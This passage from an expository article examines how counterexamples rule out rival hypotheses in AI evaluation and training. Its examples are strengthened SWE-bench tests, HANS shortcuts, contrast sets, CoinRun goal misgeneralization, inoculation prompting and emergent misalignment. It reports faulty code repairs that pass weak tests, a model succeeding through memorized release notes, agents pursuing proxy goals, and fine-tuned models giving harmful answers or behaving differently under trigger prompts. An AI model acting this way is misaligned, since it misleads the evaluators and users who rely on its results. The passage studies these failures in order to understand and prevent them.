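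The number of tests needed rises steeply with the assumed limit on states. If the lamp machine had two buttons and at most ten states, a tester could settle the matter by trying all 1,024 sequences of ten presses, resetting the machine before each one. With a limit of 20 states, the tester would need more than a million sequences. A language model's behavior can depend on everything in a long prompt, so any realistic limit would be far too large for this kind of testing.

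### Rivals nobody has thought of

Proofs and lists of this kind need a defined space of hypotheses, which science often lacks. The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), calls the resulting difficulty the problem of *unconceived alternatives*. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than the other theories they have considered. Stanford argues from the history of science that they have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well, some of which later scientists accepted. Present-day scientists are probably in the same position, so eliminating a theory's known rivals supports it less than it seems to.

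ReplaySCM is partly protected from this problem. *Not*, *and* and *or* can express every Boolean rule, so a rival mechanism cannot depend on a concept that the benchmark's language lacks. A search can miss a rival only because it is too long or too unusual to reach. ARCANA's colored-grid puzzles have no such guarantee, because a solver may connect the grids with an idea that never occurred to the designers.

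One reply to Stanford is that a bounded claim can be useful even if unconceived rivals exist outside its bounds. If an evaluator has ruled out every rival mechanism with up to four inputs, any rival that a model submits must contain a mechanism with at least five. The evaluator can check this prediction against the models' answers, and another researcher can continue the search from five inputs.

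This reply is convincing only if the class includes the kinds of rules that solvers produce. Evaluators can check this by recording the size of the wrong rules that models submit. GPT-5.4's formula for X5 would fall outside a class limited to 12 symbols but inside one limited to four inputs, so limiting inputs is the better choice in that case.

### Wider searches in code benchmarks

Code benchmarks show what has happened when researchers extended a search that had seemed adequate. A typical benchmark runs a model's program on tests the model has not seen. A wrong program that passes all of these held-out tests is like a ReplaySCM rival that passes every held-out world.

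An early example is EvalPlus (2023). It gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests and showed that the original tests were insufficient, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

More recent studies concern SWE-bench, in which models repair reported problems in real open-source software. The developers who made the original repair wrote the tests to check their own code, so they had little reason to anticipate every mistake another solution might contain. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for flaws.

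*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined repairs by three tools on this subset and introduced PatchDiff, which generates tests to reveal differences in behavior between two repairs. Comparing a model's repair with the developers' own can reveal a case where they differ, even when both pass every existing test. Someone still has to decide whether the difference is an error, because a problem report may allow several behaviors.

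Yu and colleagues searched in two stages that resemble Batzoglou's:

1. They found lines of code that a repair affected but the existing tests never ran, and generated tests for them.
2. They had a language model write faulty repairs that passed the original tests. For each one that also passed the new tests, they generated another test to reject it.

The second stage was needed because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that would reveal the fault. Three language models voted on whether each altered repair was faulty or a different correct solution.

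An earlier method, UTBoost, found tests to strengthen in only 10 of the 500 tasks, while SWE-ABS strengthened tests in 251. SWE-ABS therefore found weaknesses in at least 241 tasks where UTBoost had found none. Its strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests, or nearly 20 percent. The leading system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, and it dropped to fifth place.

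One task involved a program that passes a database password to another program. The developers' repair converts the password to text first, because the second program accepts only text. Their test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it could not detect a missing conversion. Twenty-five repairs without the conversion passed it but failed when Yu and colleagues tested passwords of other types, such as whole numbers.

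Harder tasks did not have better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where the best system solved only 46 percent of tasks, Yu and colleagues strengthened a similar share of the tests. A low score on a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the successful answers were tested thoroughly. Two rounds of testing found no fault in the 8,857 repairs that passed the strengthened SWE-bench Verified tests, but those repairs could still be wrong.

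### When an added test rejects a correct answer

Code benchmarks have a second problem that ReplaySCM avoids. The full intended behavior of software is often not written down, and a new test may require a detail that only the developers' solution happens to have. In ReplaySCM, the intended causal system generates every added world, so no added world can refute it.

This happened during the construction of SWE-ABS. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation, found 53 with new tests tied to particular features of the developers' repair, and revised or removed those tests. A flawed test may affect many repairs or none, so finding such tests in 11 percent of tasks does not mean that the tests rejected 11 percent of correct repairs.

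The original tests had similar flaws. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests required specific details of implementation and rejected many correct solutions.
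- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.
- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

These percentages apply to tasks that o3 found difficult and would probably be lower for the whole benchmark. Even so, the flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 percent of all 500.

In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description did not mention that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another, the developers had fixed three problems at once. The tests covered all three, but the description covered only one, so a model that fixed the described problem could fail because of the other two.

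A model can also pass a test like this for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included information from the release notes about when the developers had introduced that parameter. It had probably learned this in training, so its success is poor evidence that it could infer the solution from the task.

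Scores can thus fall after an evaluator adds tests because the new tests exposed wrong answers or because they rejected correct ones. To distinguish these causes, an evaluator needs correct solutions that differ from the reference. SWE-ABS also uses its altered repairs for this purpose. When the language models judged an altered repair to be equivalent to the developers' repair but a new test rejected it, Yu and colleagues had the test rewritten to be less specific. This safeguard depends on the models' judgments of equivalence, which may be wrong.

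## Test set or training set: what the added cases change

SWE-ABS adds tests for scoring finished repairs, whereas Batzoglou adds worlds to the prompt from which models infer their answers. A counterexample in a test set shows which rule a model already follows, while one in a training set leaves fewer rules that fit the evidence and so may change what the model learns.

In the earlier example, the learner's six training patterns left four rules open, including OR and XOR. If an evaluator tests the learner on the pattern 1 1 0, whose true output is 1, and it answers 0, the evaluator knows that the learner follows one of the two versions of XOR. If the evaluator adds the pattern to the training cases instead, neither version of XOR fits the training cases any longer. The pattern then has little value as a test, because the learner could answer from memory.

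A learner that answers 0 is consistent with all its training cases. Its answer shows that it preferred XOR when those cases fit both XOR and OR, but not that it cannot learn OR. To show that it cannot, the evaluator would have to add cases to the training set that rule out XOR and find that the learner still does not learn OR. Geiger and colleagues insisted on fair training sets for much the same reason.

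### Testing for a shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS for natural language inference, the sentence-entailment task that Geiger and colleagues used. They suspected that models were using a shortcut: if every word of the second sentence appears in the first, answer "entailed". Here is one pair where the shortcut works and one where it fails:

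- "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

HANS also covers two narrower shortcuts. The first is to assume that a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The second is to assume that a sentence entails any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". HANS has 30,000 pairs, and the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of them.

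McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including Google's 2018 language model BERT. They had trained the models on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's own test. On HANS, where guessing would have scored 50 percent, it scored 95 to 99 percent on cases where the shortcuts give the right answer, but only 4 to 16 percent on cases where they give the wrong one.

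BERT therefore answered "entailed" to nearly every HANS pair, as a model using the shortcuts would. But in every HANS pair, the words of the second sentence all appear in the first, so the scores alone don't show whether BERT checks for shared words or answers "entailed" to any short, simple pair.

BERT's training data contained little evidence against the word shortcut. In MNLI, 2,158 training pairs support it and 261 contradict it. The shortcut is not strictly a rival hypothesis, because it doesn't fit those 261 pairs. However, 133 of them have a negation only in the first sentence, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn the shortcut with an exception for negation. That would leave 128 contradicting pairs, or 0.03 percent of the training set, and a network can get those wrong with almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

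### Small edits that change the answer

HANS tests shortcuts that its designers named in advance. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took a less targeted approach in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. Experts made small edits to existing test items, usually so that the correct answer changed. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

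For example, "with local US commanders" modifies "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but "with great urgency" modifies "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A program that looks only at the words "demanded talks with" will give the same answer for both sentences and get one of them wrong.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. All ten models did worse on the edited items, and the drop was often much larger when they had to be consistent. Four of the results were:

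| Task | Score on original items | Score on edited items | Sets answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Questions that need arithmetic or counting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

The grammar task has 150 pairs. If the original score covers the same 150 sentences, as seems likely from the percentages, the program got exactly one of the two sentences right in 114 pairs, or 76 percent. We would expect this result from a program that mostly ignores the edited words.

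Researchers who had not written the edits took the tests for four datasets. On film reviews, they scored 94.3 percent on the originals and 93.9 percent on the edited versions, so the edits had not made the task much harder for people. On Quoref, a reading task, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 percent, while the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4 percent. Harder items may therefore explain part of the model's drop on Quoref.

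Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the model's rule is wrong near the original item, but a pass doesn't show how the model would handle edits that nobody made. They also kept the edited items out of training, because a model could have found new shortcuts in them. Other researchers do train on such edited examples, which they call counterfactually augmented data.

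### When a failed test shows a preference

Identical networks can learn different rules from the same data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit every training string:

- **Counting:** a string is true if it has equally many opening and closing brackets.
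- **Nesting:** a string is true if the numbers are equal and no bracket closes before it opens.

The counting rule labels the string "())(" true because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule labels it false because the brackets are not properly nested. Li and colleagues left such strings out of training and tested the networks on 1,000 of them. Every network had reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training. On the 1,000 test strings, one group of networks output "true" almost every time, matching the counting rule, while another group mostly output "false", matching the nesting rule.

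A third group of networks answered "true" on the separating cases whenever the string began with an opening bracket. They didn't use that rule on ordinary strings, where it would have caused many errors. Their full rule was something like "answer correctly where counting and nesting agree, and otherwise look at the first bracket". The separating cases had therefore revealed a rule other than the two the researchers built the data around.

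Networks with two or three layers learned either counting or nesting, depending on their training settings and random seed. Since networks of this depth can learn nesting, those that learned counting did so because of a bias toward that rule. Networks with one layer never learned nesting. No training case ruled out simpler rules, so the test alone cannot show whether one-layer networks were unable to learn nesting or only had a stronger bias toward simpler rules.

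Retraining can help distinguish these explanations. McCoy and colleagues added to MNLI 30,000 pairs built from the same sentence templates as HANS, but none of the pairs in HANS itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail. DA (Decomposable Attention) is a model that receives no information about word order.

| Shortcut | BERT before | BERT after | DA before | DA after |
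|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 16 | 100 | 1 | 26 |
| Unbroken stretch | 4 | 100 | 2 | 74 |
| Complete clause or phrase | 16 | 100 | 3 | 100 |

BERT could always have learned to answer these pairs correctly with suitable training. DA cannot get all the pairs with shared words right, no matter how much training data it has. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor was paid by the judge" contain the same words, so DA must give the same answer when either is paired with "The actor paid the judge", even though the correct answers differ.

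### A few counterexamples can lead to a new shortcut

BERT had trained on every template, so its perfect scores after retraining do not show that it had learned the intended rule. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with some templates left out. When they withheld sentences that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", BERT's score on them still rose from 0 to 100 percent.

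On passive sentences, however, BERT got worse at recognizing entailment. It originally got every entailed passive right, such as "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". After training that included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, it got every entailed passive wrong. The counterexamples contradicted one shortcut, but BERT had probably learned another from them, that a passive first sentence means "not entailed".

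Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this effect in a setting they could fully control. (This is Rohan Jha, who is not the Jha of the program-synthesis work described earlier.) They trained small networks to label sequences of ten numbers as 0 or 1. Each task had two features:

- A *strong* feature that always determines the label, such as the same number appearing twice in a row.
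- A *weak* feature that is easy to detect but not always reliable, namely the number 2 appearing anywhere.

The initial training set had 200,000 sequences. Half had both features and were labeled 1, and half had neither feature and were labeled 0. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 sequences with only the weak feature, labeled 0, and up to 100,000 with only the strong feature, labeled 1. They trained 1,191 networks in total, using 100 combinations of these numbers with four different strong features.

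Comparing four simple rules shows why both kinds of counterexample matter:

| Features in the sequence | True label | Weak feature present | Strong feature present | Both present | At least one present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four rules fit the initial training set. Adding weak-only cases rules out "weak feature present" and "at least one present", but not "both present". Adding strong-only cases rules out "both present", but not "at least one present". Both kinds of cases are needed to leave only the intended rule.

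The networks' results are consistent with this. The hardest strong feature was the presence of two equal numbers in a row. For that feature, when training contained 10 or fewer strong-only cases, adding weak-only cases did not improve accuracy on strong-only sequences, no matter how many were added. Across all the tasks, adding weak-only cases improved accuracy on weak-only sequences but had no significant effect on strong-only ones.

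This is a practical problem because weak-only cases are usually much easier to make. For the HANS word shortcut, a template can produce any number of pairs that share words without entailment. A strong-only case is an entailed pair with few or no shared words, which a person would probably have to write.

Adding a small number of counterexamples to the training set could make a network worse. When Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 strong-only sequences, roughly 1 percent of the training data, accuracy rose on strong-only sequences and on sequences with both features, but stayed flat or fell on the other two kinds. The networks began to answer 1 more often when the number 2 was absent, whether or not the strong feature was present. Testing on strong-only sequences alone would have shown an improvement, although the networks were no better at using the strong feature. With more counterexamples,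 accuracy began to rise on all four kinds of sequence.

Jha and colleagues interpret the early stage as a switch between two rules based on the weak feature. That is plausible, but a network that answered 1 more often on every kind of sequence would produce a similar pattern. They also found that when about 1 percent of the training data was strong-only, adding weak-only cases could reduce accuracy. They suspect the networks had learned other weak features, such as particular pairs of neighboring numbers. Those pairs would be useless in the test, which used different numbers.

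Whether networks learned to use the strong feature depended heavily on how difficult it was. When it was the presence of the number 1, networks learned it even with only one weak-only case for every 10,000 sequences containing both features. When it was two equal numbers in a row, networks often failed to use it properly even with as many weak-only cases as sequences containing both features. They had mostly stopped relying on the number 2, but they needed many strong-only cases to adopt the intended rule. The feature was learnable, since a network trained directly to detect such repeats made errors on less than 7.5 percent of sequences.

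The 1 percent figure is not a general threshold, because the networks were small and each task had one strong and one weak feature, whereas real language has many of both. Jha and colleagues note that they used initial training sets of only one size, so they cannot say whether the number of counterexamples or their share of the data matters more.

### Using a little training to explain a failed test

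A small dose of training on a difficult test can help to explain why a model failed it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had failed a special test, trained them further on a small number of similar examples, and measured them again on both the special test and the original one. They distinguished three outcomes:

| Special test after training | Original test after training | Likely explanation |
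|---|---|---|
| Much better | About the same | The original training data lacked such cases |
| About the same | About the same | The model has a weakness that a few examples do not fix |
| Better or not | Worse | The two datasets conflict in some way |

One special test added "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair, which changes how many words the sentences share but not whether one entails the other. After training on 100 such examples, fewer than 0.03 percent of the number in MNLI, a network called ESIM closed over 90 percent of the gap between its scores on the original and special tests, and its original score stayed high. By contrast, training on misspelled words hardly improved the score on the misspelling test or changed the original one.

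On questions about numbers, ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples but became much worse on the original test. It probably had not learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could answer over 80 percent of the special test. For example, when the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", the correct answer was "neutral" 95 percent of the time.

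In the reading test Geiger described, where each passage ends with a misleading sentence, a model called BiDAF trained on 400 examples. This closed more than 60 percent of the gap between its scores on misleading and ordinary passages, but it also made the model worse on ordinary ones. The model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence.

The method is useful for finding gaps in training data, but the first two outcomes are ambiguous. A model that recovers after 100 examples may have learned only to ignore "and true is true", which would also leave its original score unchanged. A model that does not recover may need more examples. Jha and colleagues' networks could detect repeated numbers, but sometimes did not rely on that feature even after training on thousands of counterexamples.

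### A coin at the end of every level

The same ambiguity can affect the goals of systems that learn from rewards. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same behaviors are optimal for both goals in every situation used for training. A system trained in such an environment may pursue the unintended goal in new situations.

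In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent starts at the left of each level, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere in the test levels, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end.

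The agent sometimes got the coin anyway because the coin was on its route. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right got it in 59.13 percent of test levels with a randomly placed coin, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, 59 percent might have looked like partial success at learning the intended goal.

The agent's wrong goal might have been to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues ran a further test in which the agent could pass through the wall. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, which supports "go right". No test with an ordinary wall could have distinguished the two goals.

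In another game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem. Training had never shown whether color or shape mattered, so the choice is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines.

Langosco and colleagues also changed the training levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of them greatly improved the agent's behavior in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was also enough to make the agent pursue coins placed anywhere. But in a maze with cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying partly on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

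How many separating levels an agent needs depends partly on how closely training approaches the best possible score. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result that follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the best score is at most 1 and the worst is 0, and that a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the two goals. An agent with the wrong goal can be perfect on all the other levels, so its average score falls short of the best possible by at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any agent within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the wrong goal can survive whenever

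$$\alpha \le \varepsilon .$$

A single counterexample is enough to eliminate a rival hypothesis in ReplaySCM, but training that adjusts a network's weights may not eliminate the same hypothesis if it rarely causes errors. For example, if 1 percent of levels distinguish between the goals and training stops within 2 percent of the best score, an agent that always ignores the coin may score high enough for training to stop.

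Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the games learned the wrong goal until about 10 percent of training levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 percent was enough. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun may therefore be too little for other tasks.

They then tried methods that favor training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on separating levels, so these methods tend to select more of them. In the maze with cheese in the corner, they led to the right goal when only 1 percent of the available levels were separating. But the methods have to estimate the best possible score, and in one game a poor estimate made one of them worse than random sampling. They also need separating levels to select from, either in the original collection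 or created by a program that edits other levels.

### Language models trained on two traits at once

Newer experiments study ambiguous training data in large language models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions, all answered in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and capital letters too, although the training data also fitted many narrower rules, such as using Spanish only for mathematics.

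Tan and colleagues repeated the training but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before each question. When they removed it for the test, the model now answered in English but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals.

This changed what the model learned without adding a counterexample. Every training answer was still in Spanish, so the data still fitted "always use Spanish", but now it also fitted "use Spanish when told to", which GPT-4.1 could already do. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

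A second experiment did include separating cases. Half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the instruction to speak Spanish appeared only with the Spanish half. The model could therefore learn from the French half how to answer without the instruction, and it reliably spoke French when tested without it. When trained with no instructions, it used Spanish about 60 percent of the time and French about 40 percent.

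### Changing the stated purpose of insecure code

Experimenters can also change whole training sets to distinguish between explanations of what training did. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic or otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented insecure code as educational.

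These two control datasets separate three possible explanations:

| Training data | Any training on code causes the effect | Insecure code causes it | Insecure code without a harmless purpose causes it | Effect observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secure code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Insecure code presented as educational | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first three columns of answers are predictions, and only the explanation about purpose matches all three results. Without the educational dataset, the explanation that insecure code is enough by itself would still have fitted the results. Each training set here is one case that can tell the hypotheses apart, and the hypotheses are about the effects of training rather than about a rule inside the model.

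Other explanations still fit, including that the models treat insecure code as a sign of bad intent and the educational purpose removes that sign. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that looked harmless, which expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some misaligned answers, but fine-tuning on popular tastes did not. An explanation based on bad intent would therefore have to cover answers that the model merely associates with bad intent.

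Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code, on unusual tastes and on answers that exploit flaws in a grading system. When they removed it for the test, misaligned answers were much rarer than after ordinary training on the same data. They also checked whether any added instruction would have this effect. For insecure code, one that described the flaws did, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code did not.

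They conclude that an educational purpose works in much the same way as these instructions. If so, the models in the educational control may lack misaligned answers because they didn't learn the harmful behavior, or because they learned to show it only in certain contexts. Ordinary test questions cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the models would give harmless answers in either case.

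Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an added instruction, then tested them with different instructions and found that some of these instructions could still bring out misaligned behavior. Models trained on the educational version behaved similarly. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) gives further evidence that harmless prompts can have this effect if they resemble the training instruction, even when standard tests suggest the behavior is gone. It also describes a version of the method in which the training instruction depends on a password. Clean examples come with incorrect passwords, so they contradict the rule "show the unwanted behavior after any password".

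## Why counterexamples built in one setting may not serve in another

A training world that contradicts the formula "X2 copies X1" is a counterexample to it for every model and in every version of the problem. But an evaluator usually wants a set of counterexamples that rules out every likely rival hypothesis. A set that does this in one setting may not do it in another, because designers choose counterexamples to refute particular rivals. Which rivals they need to refute depends on what the learner knows, which answers the rules permit and who searched for wrong answers.

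### Rivals that exist only when the order is hidden

Suppose a switch R controls two lamps, P and Q, so that P = R and Q = R, and the causal order is R, P, Q. Without interventions, all three variables are equal in every row, so the data also fit two alternative hypotheses, "Q copies P" and "P copies Q". If the prompt reveals the order, "P copies Q" is not a legal answer, because Q comes after P.

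| Added world | Refutes "Q copies P" | Refutes "P copies Q" |
|---|---|---|
| P set to the opposite of R | Yes | No |
| Q set to the opposite of R | No | Yes |

When the order is revealed, adding the first world leaves only the intended system, because P can depend only on R, which has taken both values, and Q's mechanism has been observed under all four combinations of R and P. When the order is hidden, the same evidence leaves three rivals for P's mechanism: "Q", "R and Q", and "R or Q". Ruling them out requires the second world. Support coverage doesn't detect these rivals, because it ignores variables later in the order and is already complete after the first world.

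GPT-5.4's attempt to compute X2 from X1, described earlier, was a mistake of this kind. In the intended system, X2 equals X5, except that it takes the opposite value when X7 and X8 are equal to each other and different from X3. With the order revealed, GPT-5.4 submitted an equivalent formula. With it hidden, its formula made X2 equal to 1 when an odd number of X1, X5, X7 and X8 are 1, and also when X5 and X8 are 1 and X1 is 0. X3 has disappeared, so X1 has to supply the missing information. Comparing the formulas shows when it does:

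| X7 and X8 | The two formulas agree when |
|---|---|
| Both 0 | X1 equals X3 |
| Both 1 | X1 differs from X3 |
| Different from each other | X1 is 1, or X5 and X8 are both 1 |

An experimenter who sets X1 directly can break this pattern. Batzoglou gives a held-out row with X1 = 1, X3 = 1, X5 = 0, X7 = 1 and X8 = 1. For this row, the intended system produces X2 = 0, but GPT-5.4's formula produces X2 = 1.

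This answer had already failed in four of the nine training worlds, so it was not a rival hypothesis and no one needed to add a world to refute it. If X1 had followed the pattern in every training row, the hidden-order version would have needed a counterexample. The revealed-order version would not, because there the scoring program rejects any formula for X2 that uses X1. When the order is revealed, X2 can depend only on the four earlier variables, which have 16 combinations of values. When the order is hidden, X2 can depend on any of the other seven variables, which have 128 combinations, as long as the mechanisms form no loop.

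Hiding more information from the solver allows more alternative hypotheses. In the Hidden-roots version, the solver must also work out which variables are roots. The bnlearn-based program fitted every training world in 90 of 100 problems but identified the right roots in only 79. It always fitted the worlds when it had the roots right, so 11 of its fitting answers had the wrong roots. By the same calculation, the symbolic search program gave 13 such answers. The nine language models gave only two in total, one each from Grok 4.20 and Grok 4. All of these answers would be illegal in a version that names the roots, so an audit of that version would never test them.

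### Rivals that only some searchers find

Even with the same worlds and the same rules, different searchers find different rivals. At the Extra Worlds level, 34 problems in each version had a known rival. Batzoglou's counts show which kind of system had found one:

| Problems with a rival found by | Order revealed | Order hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Language models only | 14 | 9 |
| Search programs only | 7 | 12 |
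| Both | 13 | 13 |

An audit that used only the search programs would have passed 14 of the revealed-order problems that language models had already shown to be ambiguous. An audit that used only language models would have missed 12 of the ambiguous hidden-order problems. A new model may find rival hypotheses that neither the search programs nor the earlier language models found.

### What unequal evidence costs

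At the first two ReplaySCM levels, the two versions of a problem differ only in whether they reveal the order, but at the last level their counterexamples may differ too.

These differences could raise or lower the scores. Extra worlds in the hidden-order prompt could help a model find the intended system or hurt it by making the prompt longer. GPT-5.4's gap in held-out worlds shrank from about 10 points at Extra Worlds to 4.5 at the last level. This may be because the counterexamples removed ambiguity that had been hurting the hidden-order version, or because that version received more useful worlds. Batzoglou reports the average number of training worlds across the finished problems but not for each version, so it is hard to say how unequal the evidence was.

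The audit might also have left a known rival unrefuted in one version. A rival found when the order is revealed is also a legal answer when the order is hidden, so it needs refuting in both versions. If its counterexample was added only to the revealed-order version, the rival could still fit the hidden-order version. The description of the audit does not say whether the rivals found in each version were also tested against the other version's worlds.

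### Possible remedies

Batzoglou reports no attempt to equalize the evidence at the last level, so the remedies below are proposals.

The simplest fix is to give both versions every world added to either. If a problem has 14 shared worlds, plus one added for the revealed-order version and three for the hidden-order version, both would get 18. This is logically safe because an added world can refute hypotheses but never make a refuted one fit again. The two prompts would then differ only in whether they state the order. However, both prompts would get longer, the revealed-order one by more. In the lamp example, a solver who knows the order learns nothing from the world that sets Q, so including it only lengthens the prompt.

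An evaluator who wants each version to keep its own evidence could instead repeat rows in the shorter prompt, as in the length control suggested earlier. The evidence would still be unequal, though, and a model might give the repeated cases more weight.

Testing new models requires repeating part of the audit. The first step takes little effort because a program compares each fitting answer with the intended system on every possible input and counts those that differ. If any do, the evaluator can add worlds that refute them, but scores on the enlarged problems are no longer comparable with older ones. To restore the comparison, the evaluator would have to retest every earlier model, and some may no longer be available. Keeping the old version unchanged alongside the new one would avoid this problem but require running two benchmarks.

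### Edited sentences teach some distinctions and not others

Researchers have also tested whether counterexamples carry over in language data, by training models on one kind and testing them on another. To produce *counterfactually augmented data*, people edit training examples much as Gardner and colleagues' experts edited test items. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this to the sentence pairs of natural language inference. Editing the first sentence gives the same second sentence two different labels, so a rule that uses only the second sentence can't get both pairs right. A network given only the second sentences scored 69 percent on the ordinary test, but 44 percent after retraining on data that included the edits.

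The next table gives accuracy in percent for different training sets:

| Training pairs | Original test pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 3,300 with the first sentence edited | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with the second sentence edited | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300, original and both kinds of edit | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
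| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

The model learned something from pairs with an edited first sentence that it did not learn from even 500,000 ordinary pairs. But training on one kind of edit gave poor results on the other, and training on the mixed set gave worse results on original pairs than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

Joshi and He (2021) explain how a correct edit can leave a model with the wrong rule in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose one sentence describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza, and a second sentence, which follows from it, says "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first. This rules out any rule that ignores the verb, but a model could still learn to check only the verb, and that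 rule fails when someone changes "two" to "three".

Such edits can even cause a linear model to ignore useful evidence. The two examples in an edited pair have opposite labels but the same number word, so across the edited data the number word appears unrelated to the label. The model then gives it no weight, as it would a misleading feature. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the useful information, the model predicts worse than one trained without edits.

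They tested this by training RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, using one kind of edit at a time. The baseline had 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column below is a test on one kind of edit, with accuracy in percent:

| Training data | Word swapped | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
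| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Results varied by up to about five points between random seeds, so some of the differences mean little. But the drop from 69.3 to 55.0 on negation after training on insertions is too large to dismiss as seed variation. Phrase replacements carried over best, probably because this broad category includes changes much like the others.

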